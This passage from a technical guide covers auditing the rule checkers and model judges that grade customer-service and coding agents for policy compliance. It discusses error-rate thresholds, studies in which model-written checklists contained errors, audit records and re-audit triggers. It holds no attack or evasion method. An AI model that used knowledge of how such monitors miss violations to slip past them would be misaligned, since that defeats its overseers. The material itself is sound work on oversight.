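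The auditor can turn such a standard into a minimum specificity. If violations occur in 10% of cases, the sensitivity is 90%, and at most one flag in ten may be false, the specificity must be at least 98.9%. If violations occur in only 1% of cases, it must be at least 99.9%, which would take thousands of labelled trajectories to establish. When violations are rare, having a person confirm each flag usually takes less work than proving that the checker is accurate enough to use alone.

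The type of rule should decide where the audit starts:

| Type of rule | Check first |
|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Units, and cases on either side of the limit |
| Order of events | Late events, repeated events and two orders in one conversation |
| Exception | Cases inside the exception that skip the usual steps |
| What someone said | Real messages labelled by people, including indirect agreement and refusal |
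| Situation that rarely occurs | Seeded cases, since recorded trajectories contain few or no examples |

A literal description, a few test trajectories and one independent reader may be enough for a low-stakes rule, but a rule about large payments or medical records should get every check, including a second reviewer and a labelled sample of real cases.

### Recording deviations

A company may keep a checker that it knows differs from the policy. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft 45 formal rules for three customer-service domains, then corrected them by hand. Two of the final rules were stricter than the written policy. The guard enforcing the rules stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of which broke only the stricter rules. Sankar and colleagues reported these 164 separately, so readers can see how many calls were stopped for other reasons. They also left out both rules when counting the violations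 that agents committed without the guard.

Comparing the formal rules with a model judge was more informative. The judge flagged 88 conversations in which the guard had allowed every call. Of the 97 calls it flagged, 60 concerned rules in the formal policy. In many of these, the judge lacked facts available to the guard, such as a record that a customer who wanted roaming was abroad. Another 34 concerned behavior that the formal policy doesn't cover, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. A disagreement can therefore mean that the judge is wrong, a rule is missing, or the evidence given to the checker was wrong.

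Kang and colleagues had one model call write each checklist and another compare it with the policy, correct it and log the changes. This review caught omissions and inventions in roughly 5% to 10% of cases. The researchers then compared the checklists with the policy themselves. The checklists covered 34 of the 43 policy requirements exactly and eight partially, and missed one, which forbids changing the cabin class after any flight has been flown. Five of the 48 checklist items required something the policy doesn't, and two of those had no basis in it.

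The checklists also gave the free baggage allowance for gold members in business class as three bags instead of four. Both the model that wrote the checklists and the one that reviewed them missed this error. A log of a model's corrections is worth keeping because it shows which mistakes the model tends to make, but it doesn't replace having a person compare the checklists with the policy.

### What the record should contain

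Someone who didn't take part in the audit should be able to repeat it from the record. For the owner's revised refund rule, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | The exact text, version, date and source |
| Owner's answers | The limit applies to the total per order; one answer can confirm several refunds if the agent names them; who decided this and when |
| Checker | The code, its helper functions, and the version of any model they call |
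| Rendering | The literal English description, and the model or template that produced it |
| Test cases | Each trajectory with the right verdict, the policy wording that settles it, and the checker's result |
| Error rates | Results for each kind of violation, and for a labelled sample of real trajectories from each agent |
| Known deviations | The checker may miss indirect agreement and wrongly return "violated" |
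| Open questions | Does an earlier "eligible" result still count after a later "not eligible"? Withhold the verdict until the owner decides |
| Approved uses | Compliance reports; not yet training |

If a company publishes its policy online, auditors need to be careful about which text they use. Dang and colleagues recorded which version of each project's documentation they used. They also read some files as raw text, because the displayed pages left out hidden comments. Omitting those comments could reverse a rule's meaning.

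Under SWE-CC's guidelines, reviewers should not write a note that would fit any other checker, since such a note suggests that they judged from a general impression. They also may not edit a checker during the review, because the second reviewer would then be judging different code.

### When to audit again

Some changes call for a full audit, while others need only a rerun of the stored cases.

| Change | What to do |
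|---|---|
| The policy's wording or one of the owner's answers | Audit the affected rules again from the beginning |
| The checker or a helper function | Rerun every test case and mutant, and look for changed verdicts on real trajectories |
| A tool's name, output or units | Run the checker on new trajectories and see whether the number of "not applicable" verdicts has jumped |
| A model that acts as judge or detects confirmations | Compare its verdicts with the human labels again |
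| The agent, including further training | Label a new sample, because its typical violations may have changed |
| The kind of task | Review the rules that had never applied before |
| The use of the scores | Reconsider which errors are acceptable |
| Someone confirms a wrong verdict | Add the case to the tests and look for the same fault in other checkers |

A team that borrows a checker also needs a new audit, even if the rules it was written for sound like the team's own. For example, Django and Flask both have a rule about issue numbers in commit messages, but Django requires one and Flask forbids it.

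After repairing a checker, the auditor should regrade the old trajectories, so that a change in the checker doesn't look like a change in the agents. Regrading is quick if the checker doesn't call a model. SWE-CC's checkers take at most 215 milliseconds per trajectory, so regrading all 8,000 would take less than half an hour.
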